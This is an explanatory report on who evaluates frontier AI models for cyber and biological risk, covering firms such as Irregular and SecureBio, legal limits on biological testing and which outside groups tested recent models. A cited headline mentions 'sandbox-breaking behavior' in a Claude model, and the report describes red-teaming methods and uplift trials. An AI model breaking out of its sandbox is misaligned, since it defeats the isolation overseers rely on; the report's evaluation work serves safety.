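Irregular's early clients included OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *A Frontier Fortnight* lists work on OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 family, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers at Google DeepMind used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks, and Irregular calls itself a partner of the UK government. Meta was also using it by 2026, so several competing developers now depend on the same small firm.

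Anthropic used SOLVE, a scoring framework that Irregular invented, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. SOLVE rates the difficulty of tasks that require a model to find a flaw or write an exploit. A count of solved tasks means little without difficulty ratings, because a model might solve 30 easy tasks and none that would trouble a competent defender.

The tests have changed as models have improved. In 2024, evaluators commonly pointed a model at one vulnerable part of a system and asked it to find and exploit the bug. By the end of 2025, Irregular considered such tasks too simple and had moved towards scenarios, in which the model must work its way through a simulated network. Whoever writes a scenario must understand how a whole intrusion unfolds, including what a defender would notice.

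According to The Indian Express, Irregular's staff typically give a model a target and tell it that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever is necessary to succeed. Sometimes they set it an impossible task and score the techniques it tries. A series of tests can take days or weeks. Irregular then recommends safeguards to the developer.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, also studies AI's ability to attack computer systems. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, has argued that developers need companies like Irregular and that testers and government regulators need better safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does similar testing, and university researchers wrote many of the public benchmarks. Developers also pay for shared work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit with six member companies. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole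 (2026) told a US House subcommittee that the forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations.

Many other companies sell services they call AI security, but these usually don't include capability assessment, which measures how well a model can attack other things. In HackerOne's AI red teaming, for example, people attack a customer's AI product to find its weaknesses. In the UK government's study, 13% of security firms mentioned AI security, assurance or governance. Few of them are likely to have tested an unreleased model's hacking ability, since only a handful of developers make such models and those developers already have regular evaluators.

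### The few who can attack hardened targets

Clients complain of a shortage of ordinary testers. *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing* reports waits of up to six weeks for a test and attributes the high price to the scarcity of testers. Cyber Exchange's *DSIT Publishes Latest Insights on UK Cyber Security Skills* reports that 30% of British businesses have gaps in advanced skills such as penetration testing and forensic analysis.

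Other figures suggest that employers' hiring problems are partly due to a lack of money. Advertisements for core security jobs in the UK fell by 33% in 2024, the second yearly fall in a row. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 30% of respondents attributed their skills shortages to not finding the right people, and 29% to not having the budget to hire enough. A hospital's lack of money for testers is a real security problem, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could find them. A well-funded developer can schedule its work around a six-week wait.

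Exploits against hardened targets are harder to buy. A modern browser has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to chain together several flaws, each of which gets past a different layer. A tester who has ten days to examine a client's entire network cannot spend months on a single program. Ordinary testers look mainly for known flaws, weak passwords and careless settings. These are enough to get into many companies, so a tester can do this work well for an entire career without ever writing an exploit for Chrome.

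Bounties give some idea of how much more some findings are worth than others. In 2025, Google paid $250,000 to researchers who demonstrated a full chain of attacks that escaped Chrome's sandbox, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. That is 500 times the median HackerOne reward in 2023. Google spent a little over $3.7 million on Chrome flaws of every kind that year, enough for at most about 15 such chains at that price.

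People with hacking skill can also sell their work elsewhere. Governments want exploits for spying and military operations, and brokers buy exploits to resell to them. Technology companies hire some of the same people to find flaws in their products before anyone else does. Spy agencies and brokers usually insist on secrecy, because once the software's maker learns of a flaw and fixes it, the exploit stops working on updated machines. Some of the best work therefore never appears in bug bounty records or conference talks.

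This weakens public proof of skill where an evaluator most needs it. A developer can look up a beginner's competition results, but it may have to take a former government hacker's record on trust or rely on the word of former colleagues. Outsiders likewise can judge Irregular's claims about its own staff only indirectly, by the quality of the tests the company publishes.

The secrecy covers particular exploits and operations, but not the skill itself. A former government hacker can download Chrome on a home computer, look for a new flaw in it, and show the result to an employer or to Google. The work might take months and find nothing, but it would be legal, and a successful exploit would be easy to verify. So even the scarcest hacking skill has an open market alongside the secret one.

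Evaluators can also use scarce hacking experts sparingly because programs do most of the scoring. Even in Astra's open-ended attacks, OpenAI's experts only supervised and checked the results. A developer may need only a few such experts for each release, but it has to compete for them with employers who can offer them far more work.

### What AI agents are doing to the trade

AI agents have been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024. According to Meserole's testimony, an agent found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, during a US government competition that year. In 2025, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20 unknown flaws in widely used software. Agents that can do this might also replace the people who sell ordinary penetration tests.

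So far, most testers use AI as an assistant. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by CREST, an accreditation body for testing companies, which found that 81% of firms offering threat-led tests had gone beyond experimenting with AI, although they gave it limited autonomy. IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey in which 98% of testers used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it chain a known exploit into a longer attack without supervision.

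Security testers use AI much more for some tasks than for others. *AI pentesting in 2026* (Pentest-Tools.com, 2026) surveyed 158 security practitioners who already used AI tools. About 74% used them for scanning and finding vulnerabilities, and 69% for writing reports. Only 37% used them to exploit flaws and chain attacks, and 25% for the work that follows a break-in. Among those who had used AI to generate findings, 88% had seen results that needed significant manual checking.

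Security professionals seem to have lost confidence in fully automated testing as they gained experience with it. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals lose faith in fully automated AI testing* (2026) reports that the share who trusted it fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and that 78% had seen automated tools miss critical vulnerabilities. These figures, like those in IT Brew's article, come from Cobalt, a penetration-testing company with a commercial interest in the conclusion that clients still need human testers. The surveys are therefore better evidence of caution in the trade than of what the newest models can do.

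Infosecurity Magazine's article on human testing reaches the opposite conclusion, based on its writer's trials of several AI tools alongside human testers. The tools were much faster and, in the writer's judgment, at least as accurate. These are one person's comparisons, and they need not contradict the surveys. An agent could match a human tester on most jobs and still be too risky to leave alone on a live system, where a failed exploit might shut down a client's business. An AI developer testing a model against a disposable copy has much less reason for caution, provided the copy is isolated.

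Employment figures are also ambiguous. In the latest British government study, security staff at service companies, which include the penetration-testing firms, rose only from 42,232 to 42,425. Across the whole security sector, revenue grew by 11% but employment grew by 3%, the slowest rate since the series began in 2018. The slowdown probably began for reasons other than AI, since job advertisements had been falling since 2023 and many of the accounts behind the study cover 2024 and early 2025, before the strongest agents existed. AI doing more of the work could also produce this pattern, but it is too early to say how much it has added to the slowdown.

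AI may also create work for people who can tell a serious flaw from a false alarm. HackerOne's count of valid reports that companies had not yet fixed rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies were fixing critical flaws faster. Reports about source code tripled in a year. Security leaders told HackerOne that validating a critical finding took an average of 30 hours. If agents keep making flaws easier to find, checking and repairing them will make up a larger share of the work.

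Even a large fall in demand for routine testers would help AI evaluators only a little. Those testers could write more tasks of ordinary difficulty, but the leading models already solve most of them. Meserole told the subcommittee that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, meaning that most leading models score too well for the results to distinguish them. Evaluators need people who can design harder tasks and recognise an unfamiliar attack when a model produces one.

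Automation could eventually make expert hackers scarcer. Many experts learned through paid work on ordinary systems, including the scanning and report writing that companies now give to AI. Beginners could still practise on public competitions and old vulnerabilities, but they might need years of this before being useful to an employer. The 2026 surveys do not show whether this has started, and since training an expert can take a decade, the effect on the number of top experts would appear late.

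## The small pool of people who understand biological threats

Penetration testers can legally attack a company's network because the company permits it, but nobody can give such permission for a biological weapon. Companies that grow dangerous microbes to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests sell some of the knowledge a biological tester needs, but nobody sells practice biological attacks from start to finish. AI developers therefore have no equivalent trade to recruit biological testers from.

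### What the law forbids and what it allows

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars member states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes (treaty text published by NTI, 1972). It also bars them from helping others acquire biological weapons and requires them to prohibit these weapons within their own territory.

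Each government therefore needs criminal laws that apply to individuals. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person who possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or any organisation to do so, can go to prison for life. Possessing a type or quantity of agent that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies carries up to ten years in prison. Making or possessing the smallpox virus without the US health secretary's authorisation carries at least 25 years.

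Apart from the smallpox rule, these prohibitions depend mainly on purpose. A registered laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and its staff will learn things that an attacker would also need to know. But they could not lawfully make the bacteria in quantity and practise spreading them in order to cause harm.

Governments have rehearsed parts of the process under the exemption for protective work. In 1999 and 2000, a US Defense Department project called Bacchus built a small production plant from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same. The team made a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium. The public first heard of the project from *The New York Times* in 2001, so people outside government could learn little from it.

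The same laws limit research on AI. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. In the study he described, Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin and other software to predict which designs would still work. They found that the checks used by companies that make DNA to order missed some of these designs. The researchers did not make the toxin, and Moulange said that doing so would have broken the convention and many national laws. They could therefore only predict that the designs would work, whereas a security researcher could have run the attack.

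### Registered laboratories and vetted staff

US law restricts who may handle the most dangerous agents, even for peaceful purposes. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and the Department of Agriculture run together, regulates work with a list of microbes and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Before an institution can hold any of them, it must register, name the people who will have access and describe their work. Inspectors visit before the work can begin. The FBI checks each person's records, and the approval lasts three years.

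At the end of 2024, the programme had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people. Just over half of the institutions (119) could work with Tier 1 agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. About 39 of the institutions (17%) were companies. By comparison, about 870 British security firms mention penetration testing or red teaming on their websites.

The table shows which institutions had approval for each type of laboratory. Biosafety levels describe how much protection a laboratory provides, and level 4 is the highest.

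| Biosafety level | All institutions | Companies | Universities and colleges | Federal government | State and local government | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 17 | 21 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 181 | 16 | 69 | 20 | 65 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

*An institution can appear in more than one row.*

No company was approved for level 4 work, so a developer could not hire a US commercial laboratory to do it. New suppliers also appear slowly. The programme approved seven new registrations in 2024, including one from a 2019 application. Over the ten years to 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations, and the total number of registrations fell in most years.

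Few people fail the background check itself. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Some who expected to fail may not have applied, but the need for a registered employer probably keeps out far more. A hacker can practise at home between jobs, but a scientist who kept a sample after leaving a registered laboratory would risk up to five years in prison.

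Counts for the rest of the world are less complete. Koblentz (2023), a biodefence scholar, told a US House committee that 27 countries had 69 level 4 laboratories in 2023, including some that were planned or under construction. The total was 59 two years earlier. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, found no comprehensive list of level 3 laboratories or even of the institutions that house them, so CSET's researchers used scientific papers to look for them.

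### Why a buyer can check so little

A developer can tell from a virologist's published papers what that person can do in a laboratory, but seldom whether they can judge how an attacker would work, because much of the evidence on that subject is secret. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the closest thing to real data on whether terrorists have attempted biological attacks is classified. He cited Jeff Alstott, formerly of the research organisation RAND, who told a Senate committee that classified records contained evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Alstott could not give the details, so outsiders cannot check the claim. A developer would likewise struggle to assess a job applicant whose best work was on those records.

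Experts also withhold unclassified information because publishing it could help an attacker. Moulange mentioned in the interview that people can obtain ricin from living organisms, but declined to explain how. SecureBio has kept several tests private, including World Class Bio and its test on human pathogens, so the people who wrote the questions cannot show them to their next employer.

Even experts' opinions can be hard to trace to a person. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, more than a dozen biosecurity experts discussed AI on condition of anonymity, and several disagreed sharply. One considered ChatGPT no threat, while another feared that AI systems would soon help an attacker without much prompting. A developer that hired only one of these experts could get a very different assessment depending on which one it chose. Because the interviews are anonymous, the developer could not use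 them to check an expert's views before hiring.

Both fields involve secrets, but a former government hacker can demonstrate their skill on a legal target. Someone who has spent years studying biological attacks has no equivalent way to prove their skill, so employers have to rely more on references, past jobs and the judgment of people already in the field, which favours candidates those people know.

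### From life scientists to threat assessors

Life scientists are numerous, but their total is of little use here because it includes people in unrelated fields, such as ecologists who count seabirds. Virologists are more relevant, but official US job statistics group them with other microbiologists, including people who check food for bacteria. The statistics therefore don't give a separate count of virologists, just as they don't give one for penetration testers.

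Virologists also know much less about one another's work than the job title suggests. The virologists in SecureBio's baseline scored poorly on the Virology Capabilities Test even in their own specialities, and Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the best teams of experts reached only about 40%. A developer that wants to cover virology well therefore needs several specialists.

The number of people with hands-on experience of the relevant methods is also uncertain. The closest available count for the United States is the 8,902 people approved by the Federal Select Agent Program, but that figure includes compliance officials and people who work only on diseases of crops or livestock. The two agents that institutions most often register with the Department of Agriculture are bird viruses, and a specialist in either may know little about human pandemics. The figure also leaves out researchers who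 work only on viruses the program doesn't cover, such as ordinary seasonal flu, even though scientists grow many of those viruses with similar methods.

Threat assessment doesn't require a licence, so no register lists everyone who does it. One of the experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* said that "only a small cohort of experts worldwide" had spent more than a few hundred hours on problems involving AI and biology. A few hundred hours is only a couple of months of full-time work. Another expert thought the field had no established experts yet. Both remarks were about a year old when 80,000 Hours published them, and the number of experts has probably grown since.

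Attendance at specialist meetings gives a rough idea of the pool's size. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 workshop in Paris, held by RAND and NTI, for about 25 leading experts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the federation gathered more than 50 people in Washington that June, including AI specialists and congressional staff. Neither meeting tried to invite everyone in the field, so the full pool must be larger, but these numbers are small for an international specialty.

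Governments once trained far more people for this work. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* puts the staff of the American biological weapons programme at about 4,500 during the Second World War, including many technical experts. President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, so someone who joined that year at 25 would now be about 82. The Soviet programme lasted longer, so some of its veterans may be younger. But nearly everyone an American developer could hire today has learned about such weapons from defensive work, intelligence or history.

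The last step is to find people who can pass a developer's checks and want the job. People approved to handle dangerous microbes still need a separate security clearance to see secret intelligence. Willingness is harder to measure. Some biosecurity experts think technology companies exaggerate how easily people could misuse biology, and may see little point in testing chatbots. But one of the anonymous experts knew several people who had left biosecurity for AI within a year, and worried about what biosecurity would lose if they did not return.

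### The organisations that hold the skill

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded SecureBio, which is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One part of the organisation looks for signs of new pathogens in genetic data, including data from sewage, and another tests AI models. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that the AI team had tripled its headcount during 2025, but they gave no absolute number, so the growth could mean a handful of new staff or dozens.

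SecureBio's AI team includes virologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers and policy specialists, so it tripled in size without needing three times as many virologists. SecureBio has advertised a software job on the team that required no biology background. Tests in which an AI agent uses scientific software take a lot of programming, and programmers are much easier to find than people who can judge a biological threat. Mueller and Donoughe also credit a multi-year grant with allowing SecureBio to hire, so a lack of money, as well as a shortage of candidates, had limited its growth.

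SecureBio's other work may give people some of the experience its AI team needs. SecureBio's job advertisement for a *Genomic Biosecurity Scientist* describes someone who investigates suspicious genetic data, works out where it probably came from, judges how serious the threat is and helps write the procedures for responding to an urgent alarm. A biologist who did this for a few years would get regular practice at judging threats, which most laboratory jobs don't provide.

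Even for a technical role, SecureBio seeks someone trustworthy with sensitive information. Its job advertisement *Bioinformatics Engineer* offers a starting salary of $110,000 to $150,000, a range that includes the median pay of American information security analysts. One advertisement for a job outside AI testing is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that SecureBio has to pay far above ordinary security salaries.

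Rocco Casagrande founded Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that helped OpenAI write its 60 questions on tacit knowledge. Gryphon had worked on biosafety and biosecurity since 2005, and Deloitte bought substantially all of its assets in late April 2024. *Deloitte buys Gryphon Scientific in biosecurity and public health capability expansion push* (Edwards, 2024) reports that the price was undisclosed and that the staff who moved included scientists, programmers, data analysts, public health specialists and policy professionals. Like SecureBio, Gryphon combined several professions because few people cover all of them.

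The sale put Gryphon, one of the few specialist firms, inside Deloitte, a very large general consultancy. Gryphon's former staff can now draw on Deloitte's resources, but they have more clients to serve, and Deloitte planned to use them in its work on public health and emergency preparedness. System cards can make the field look larger than it is. OpenAI credits Gryphon with its questions and Anthropic credits Deloitte with helping develop its virology exercises, but some of the same people may have worked on both.

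RAND, which has long advised the US government on security, published a red-team study in 2024 of whether AI could help people plan a large biological attack. Organisations like RAND can bring biologists together with people who have studied terrorism or worked in intelligence. Many of those people come from government, and some return to it, so RAND and the government partly draw on the same pool of staff.

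Government laboratories have the best access to dangerous agents. Five of the eight American institutions with level 4 approval belong to the federal government. The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick and Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down study pathogens to protect people from them, and some of their scientists can read classified intelligence. An AI developer can rarely hire these scientists for a few weeks, because they have full-time jobs, usually need permission to do paid work elsewhere and must keep secret much of what makes them useful. The developer generally has to reach an agreement with the institution instead, which then chooses who does the work.

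### Laboratory skill and threat expertise

There are enough ordinary laboratory biologists to meet OpenAI's needs. Universities train many of them, and companies that supply experts to AI developers already hire scientists by the hour to write questions and grade answers. The scientists in two of OpenAI's small baseline panels did not need a career in biodefence. If OpenAI had wanted 100 scientists for each panel, cost and effort would probably have stopped it before the supply of biologists did.

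The rarer skill is knowing how laboratory steps fit into an attack. An expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* described it as understanding a biological weapon as a system. Someone who wants to make a particular virus can ask how to grow it, but most would-be attackers would not know which other questions to ask. An assessor has to know those questions to test whether an AI model would supply them.

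The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo showed that technical training could be insufficient for making a biological weapon. According to CSIS, the cult tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars. It completed many of the necessary steps but still failed. One mistake was using a strain of anthrax meant for vaccines. A microbiologist could explain why that strain was harmless. A threat assessor would also know that a real group had made this mistake, and could test whether a model would have corrected it.

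Esvelt drew a similar distinction in 2022 testimony to Congress, which CSIS quotes. He compared biology to a world where anyone could order weapons-grade plutonium by post and thousands of engineers could assemble a bomb, but nobody knew exactly which design would work. On this view, plenty of people can do the laboratory work, and the main protection is that they don't know what to build. The comparison may understate how hard the laboratory work is, since experienced virologists often disagree about why an experiment failed. But it explains why a developer can't replace a threat expert with ten more laboratory biologists.

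Recruiters look for people who know both biology and biological risk. Wing advertised for a *GenAI Biosecurity Expert* to probe AI models for biological dangers, and asked for a doctorate in a field such as virology or genetics as well as experience with biological risk. A master's degree and five years of relevant experience could replace the doctorate, but not the experience with risk. A London job listed on the Effective Altruism job board in 2026 was for a virologist who could design AI evaluations and judge the practical risks that the results revealed. Each employer wanted one person to do work that SecureBio divides among a team.

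Dividing the work eases the shortage considerably. A threat expert can decide what a test should measure, and virologists who have never studied terrorism can write most of the questions. OpenAI did something like this when it used scientific and biosecurity leaders to identify bottlenecks and ordinary scientists to set baselines. The threat expert still has to read the finished questions, because a technically excellent question may concern a step no attacker would need, but reading them takes far less time than writing them all.

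Improvements in AI may make the shortage even worse. Claude Opus 5 did much better on the Virology Capabilities Test than the best human teams Moulange mentioned. Another panel of ordinary virologists would add little to what developers already know about such a model. Developers now need people who can recognise a good answer that most virologists would miss, or who can tell whether a model matches the handful of leading specialists in Anthropic's definition of CB-2. Like the best exploit developers, these people are scarce because very few people in the world can do the work. In biology, secrecy and the law also make them harder to find and their judgment harder to check.

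### Whether the field is too secret

Some of this secrecy may do more harm than good. It makes threat assessment hard for newcomers to learn unless an organisation such as SecureBio takes them on, and it means the public is expected to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting proposed publishing the main findings of AI tests, for democratic accountability, and sharing the sensitive details only with selected people.

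Biologists have argued before about how much dangerous detail to publish. In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details from two papers on bird flu viruses that scientists had altered to spread between ferrets. Critics replied that other scientists needed the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The board reconsidered in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. Experts who had studied the same manuscripts disagreed about what was safe to print, so a general rule in favour of openness or secrecy would not have settled the matter.

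The best argument for secrecy is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous method after publishing it. A security researcher can wait until a company has fixed a flaw before explaining the attack, but biology has no equivalent of a software update. Even a fast vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and an attacker could use the published method in the meantime.

Research with a peaceful purpose can also reveal something dangerous. CSIS describes how two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000, hoping to improve vaccines and cancer treatments. Horsepox is closely related to smallpox, and the journal *Science* reported that a small team with little specialised knowledge could probably recreate smallpox in half a year. An attacker could have learned from the scientists' success that recreating smallpox, though harder, was feasible.

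This is a strong reason to withhold methods and the most dangerous test questions, but not facts that would be useless to an attacker, such as how many virologists tested a model or how long they spent on it. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes how many institutions work at each level of containment, which agents they most often hold and how many samples they lost (nine reports in 2024). It keeps its database of the institutions and people involved secure. AI developers and their evaluators could publish staffing figures in the same way, but most have not. SecureBio reported that its AI team tripled but gave no headcount, so readers can't tell how large the team is.

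Harder cases are more sensitive than a staffing figure but less sensitive than a method. A list of the steps at which models still fail would help safety researchers choose what to study, but an attacker might also use it to work out where to seek human help. The people best qualified to decide whether to publish such a list usually belong to the same small group that wrote the tests.

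## Which work is contracted out, to whom, and who pays

Paying an outsider to test a model makes most sense for an AI developer under four conditions. There should be many competent suppliers, so that the developer can compare them and replace a bad one. The developer must be able to check the quality of what it buys, and to share the material without much danger. The tests should also be reusable, because a supplier that sells the same test to several clients can charge each of them less.

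Cyber assessment is fairly well suited to contracting out. Many firms sell authorised hacking, a program can confirm that an exploit worked, and most benchmarks use software flaws that are already public. Suppliers can reuse their test tasks until models solve nearly all of them.

Biology clearly meets only the condition about reuse, because several developers can buy the same set of questions. SecureBio licenses its tests to more than one developer, and Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited them in model cards or risk frameworks. Biology doesn't clearly meet the other conditions because few organisations understand biological threats, nobody can safely carry out a dangerous plan to check an expert's judgement of it, and a good test question could help an attacker.

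Developers get at least as much outside help in biology as in cyber, and several of them use the same small cyber firm. The reasoning above implies instead that a developer would spread its cyber testing across many firms and keep biology in-house, apart from buying test questions.

### Who tested recent models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and ran most of the model's evaluations in-house. The model's card reports four tests of cyber capability, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which outside researchers wrote and published. For the biological tests, Anthropic drew on six other organisations. SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety helped write some of the tests. Dyno Therapeutics worked on two design tests, and Frontier Design Group worked on an exercise for teams of biologists.

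The four conditions show when outside work is likely to be cheap and reliable, but not whether a developer needs it. For cyber assessment, a developer can hire hackers as permanent staff and keep them busy testing each new model. Public benchmarks provide free tasks, and programs score the results. In biology, a developer might need a plant disease specialist for two days and then have no more work for them. Developers therefore tend to contract out biological work because specialists are scarce, even though that scarcity also makes the work harder to check.

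OpenAI gets outside help with both cyber and biological assessment. SecureBio has tested three of OpenAI's leading models in a row, starting with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is covered in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI also used Sequitur Research, which tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out, according to Turner. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed outside biological tests by SecureBio and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

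Google and xAI have given less detail. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate". The blogger thezvi complained that Google did not name the outside testers of Gemini 3, so nobody could ask them to confirm its account. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes cyber and biological assessments under the company's own framework.

The table shows who ran the tests. It leaves out organisations that only helped to write them.

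| Developer and model | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | In-house; institutional partner: UK AI Security Institute | In-house; contracted evaluators: SecureBio, Sequitur Research |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | In-house; contracted evaluator: Irregular; institutional partner: UK AI Security Institute | In-house; contracted evaluator: SecureBio |
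| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | In-house; contracted evaluator: Irregular | In-house; contracted evaluator: SecureBio; institutional partner: US CAISI |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | In-house | In-house; contracted evaluator: Frontier Design Group |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | In-house | In-house; contracted evaluators: Frontier Design Group, Dyno Therapeutics |
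| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | In-house; institutional partner: UK AI Security Institute | In-house; contracted evaluator: Dyno Therapeutics |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | In-house | In-house |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | In-house; outside testers unnamed | In-house; outside testers unnamed |
| Meta (by 2026) | Contracted evaluator: Irregular | SecureBio's tests; unclear who ran them |

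*The table lists known testers, so "In-house" does not rule out others.*

The entry for Mythos 5.2 may be incomplete. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested the model before release. The article does not specify which field the institute tested. The table puts Frontier Design under biology because of its work on Mythos 5.1.

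Developers that buy the same test do not always report it the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several model reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. So although sharing a supplier saves developers money, it does not necessarily let outsiders compare their models.

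### How Anthropic divided up its biological tests

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. It recruited participants through Sepal AI and Mercor, marketplaces that find people for AI work, and Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic interpreted the results alongside those of its other tests and could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards it called ASL-3, so it released the model with them.

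The trial needed very different people as participants and graders. The participants represented attackers without rare expertise, so a marketplace could find them quickly and replace anyone who dropped out. Anthropic's employees would have been poor substitutes because they are unusually skilled at getting good answers from Claude. The graders had to recognise where a plan would fail, which far fewer people can do. Deloitte had gained such people by buying Gryphon Scientific.

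Using Deloitte as an outside grader meant that Anthropic did not grade its own product, but Deloitte still worked for Anthropic, and Anthropic decided what the grades meant for the release. Dividing the work among suppliers also created a security risk, because every completed plan was potentially dangerous and each supplier added more people who might see one.

The exercise with Frontier Design Group on Mythos 5.1 used a safer subject, protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Five teams had 16 hours to write a plan. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using AI models. The biologists on two teams specialized in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans and could not reliably tell which came from specialists. The best team with a general microbiologist beat one of the specialist teams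 on every measure.

If larger exercises confirm this, developers may be able to use more generalists as test participants, but they would still need specialists to judge the results. The specialists in this exercise noticed that several resistance genes would interfere with one another, a problem missing from the model's output. General biologists might have missed it when grading.

Anthropic has since used larger groups. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which describes two scenarios with 16 participants each, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. The graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures are the graders' judgments, so a developer that changed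 its graders might get different figures.

The expert red teaming of Mythos 5.1 shows how much the choice of experts can matter. Anthropic asked them to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search would provide) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, a rating that would have been much more reassuring on its own.

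Anthropic makes the final judgment itself. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers urged Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests for CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, and to have them conduct independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. An independent assessment would go further than any contract described here, because the third party would interpret the evidence as well as supply some of it.

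### Why rival developers use Irregular

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all used Irregular, but they don't all buy the same service. Irregular ran its own tests on GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic added CyScenarioBench, one of Irregular's test suites, to its evaluations of Opus 5. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, Irregular's staff work inside AI laboratories, though Sequoia is an investor in Irregular and wrote the piece to promote it.

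Irregular has succeeded partly because few people can attack hardened targets. But other security firms also employ such people, so hacking skill alone doesn't explain why so many developers chose Irregular.

Access to unreleased models probably matters more. An evaluator may need a version without the usual safeguards, and each additional firm that receives one increases the chance of a leak or theft. Developers may therefore prefer a firm that has already kept their secrets, even if another has equally good hackers. Irregular has a strong reason to be discreet because it works for several rival developers and could lose them all by betraying one.

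Evaluators also have little time. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the team delivered preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. A new supplier that needed three weeks to agree a contract and pass security checks would have missed the whole test. This example comes from biology, but a cyber firm on a similar schedule would face the same problem.

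A cyber evaluator also needs software that lets a model work for hours, records what it does and keeps it isolated. Few penetration testers have had reason to build this. Poor tools can distort a result, as some of the biology teams found when they used Mythos 5.2. They reported significant operational problems that came from Anthropic's products and tools, not necessarily from the model. An inexperienced evaluator might mistake such problems for a lack of ability in the model.

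Work that needs less privileged access can attract many more people. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) says it has a community of more than 23,000 people who try to make AI systems break their rules. They can test a model's safeguards while these are switched on, so a developer doesn't have to give thousands of strangers an unprotected model. OpenAI has also run a bug bounty for biology. This suggests that access, as well as skill, limits the number of evaluators, although getting around a safeguard is also easier to learn than breaking into a hardened browser.

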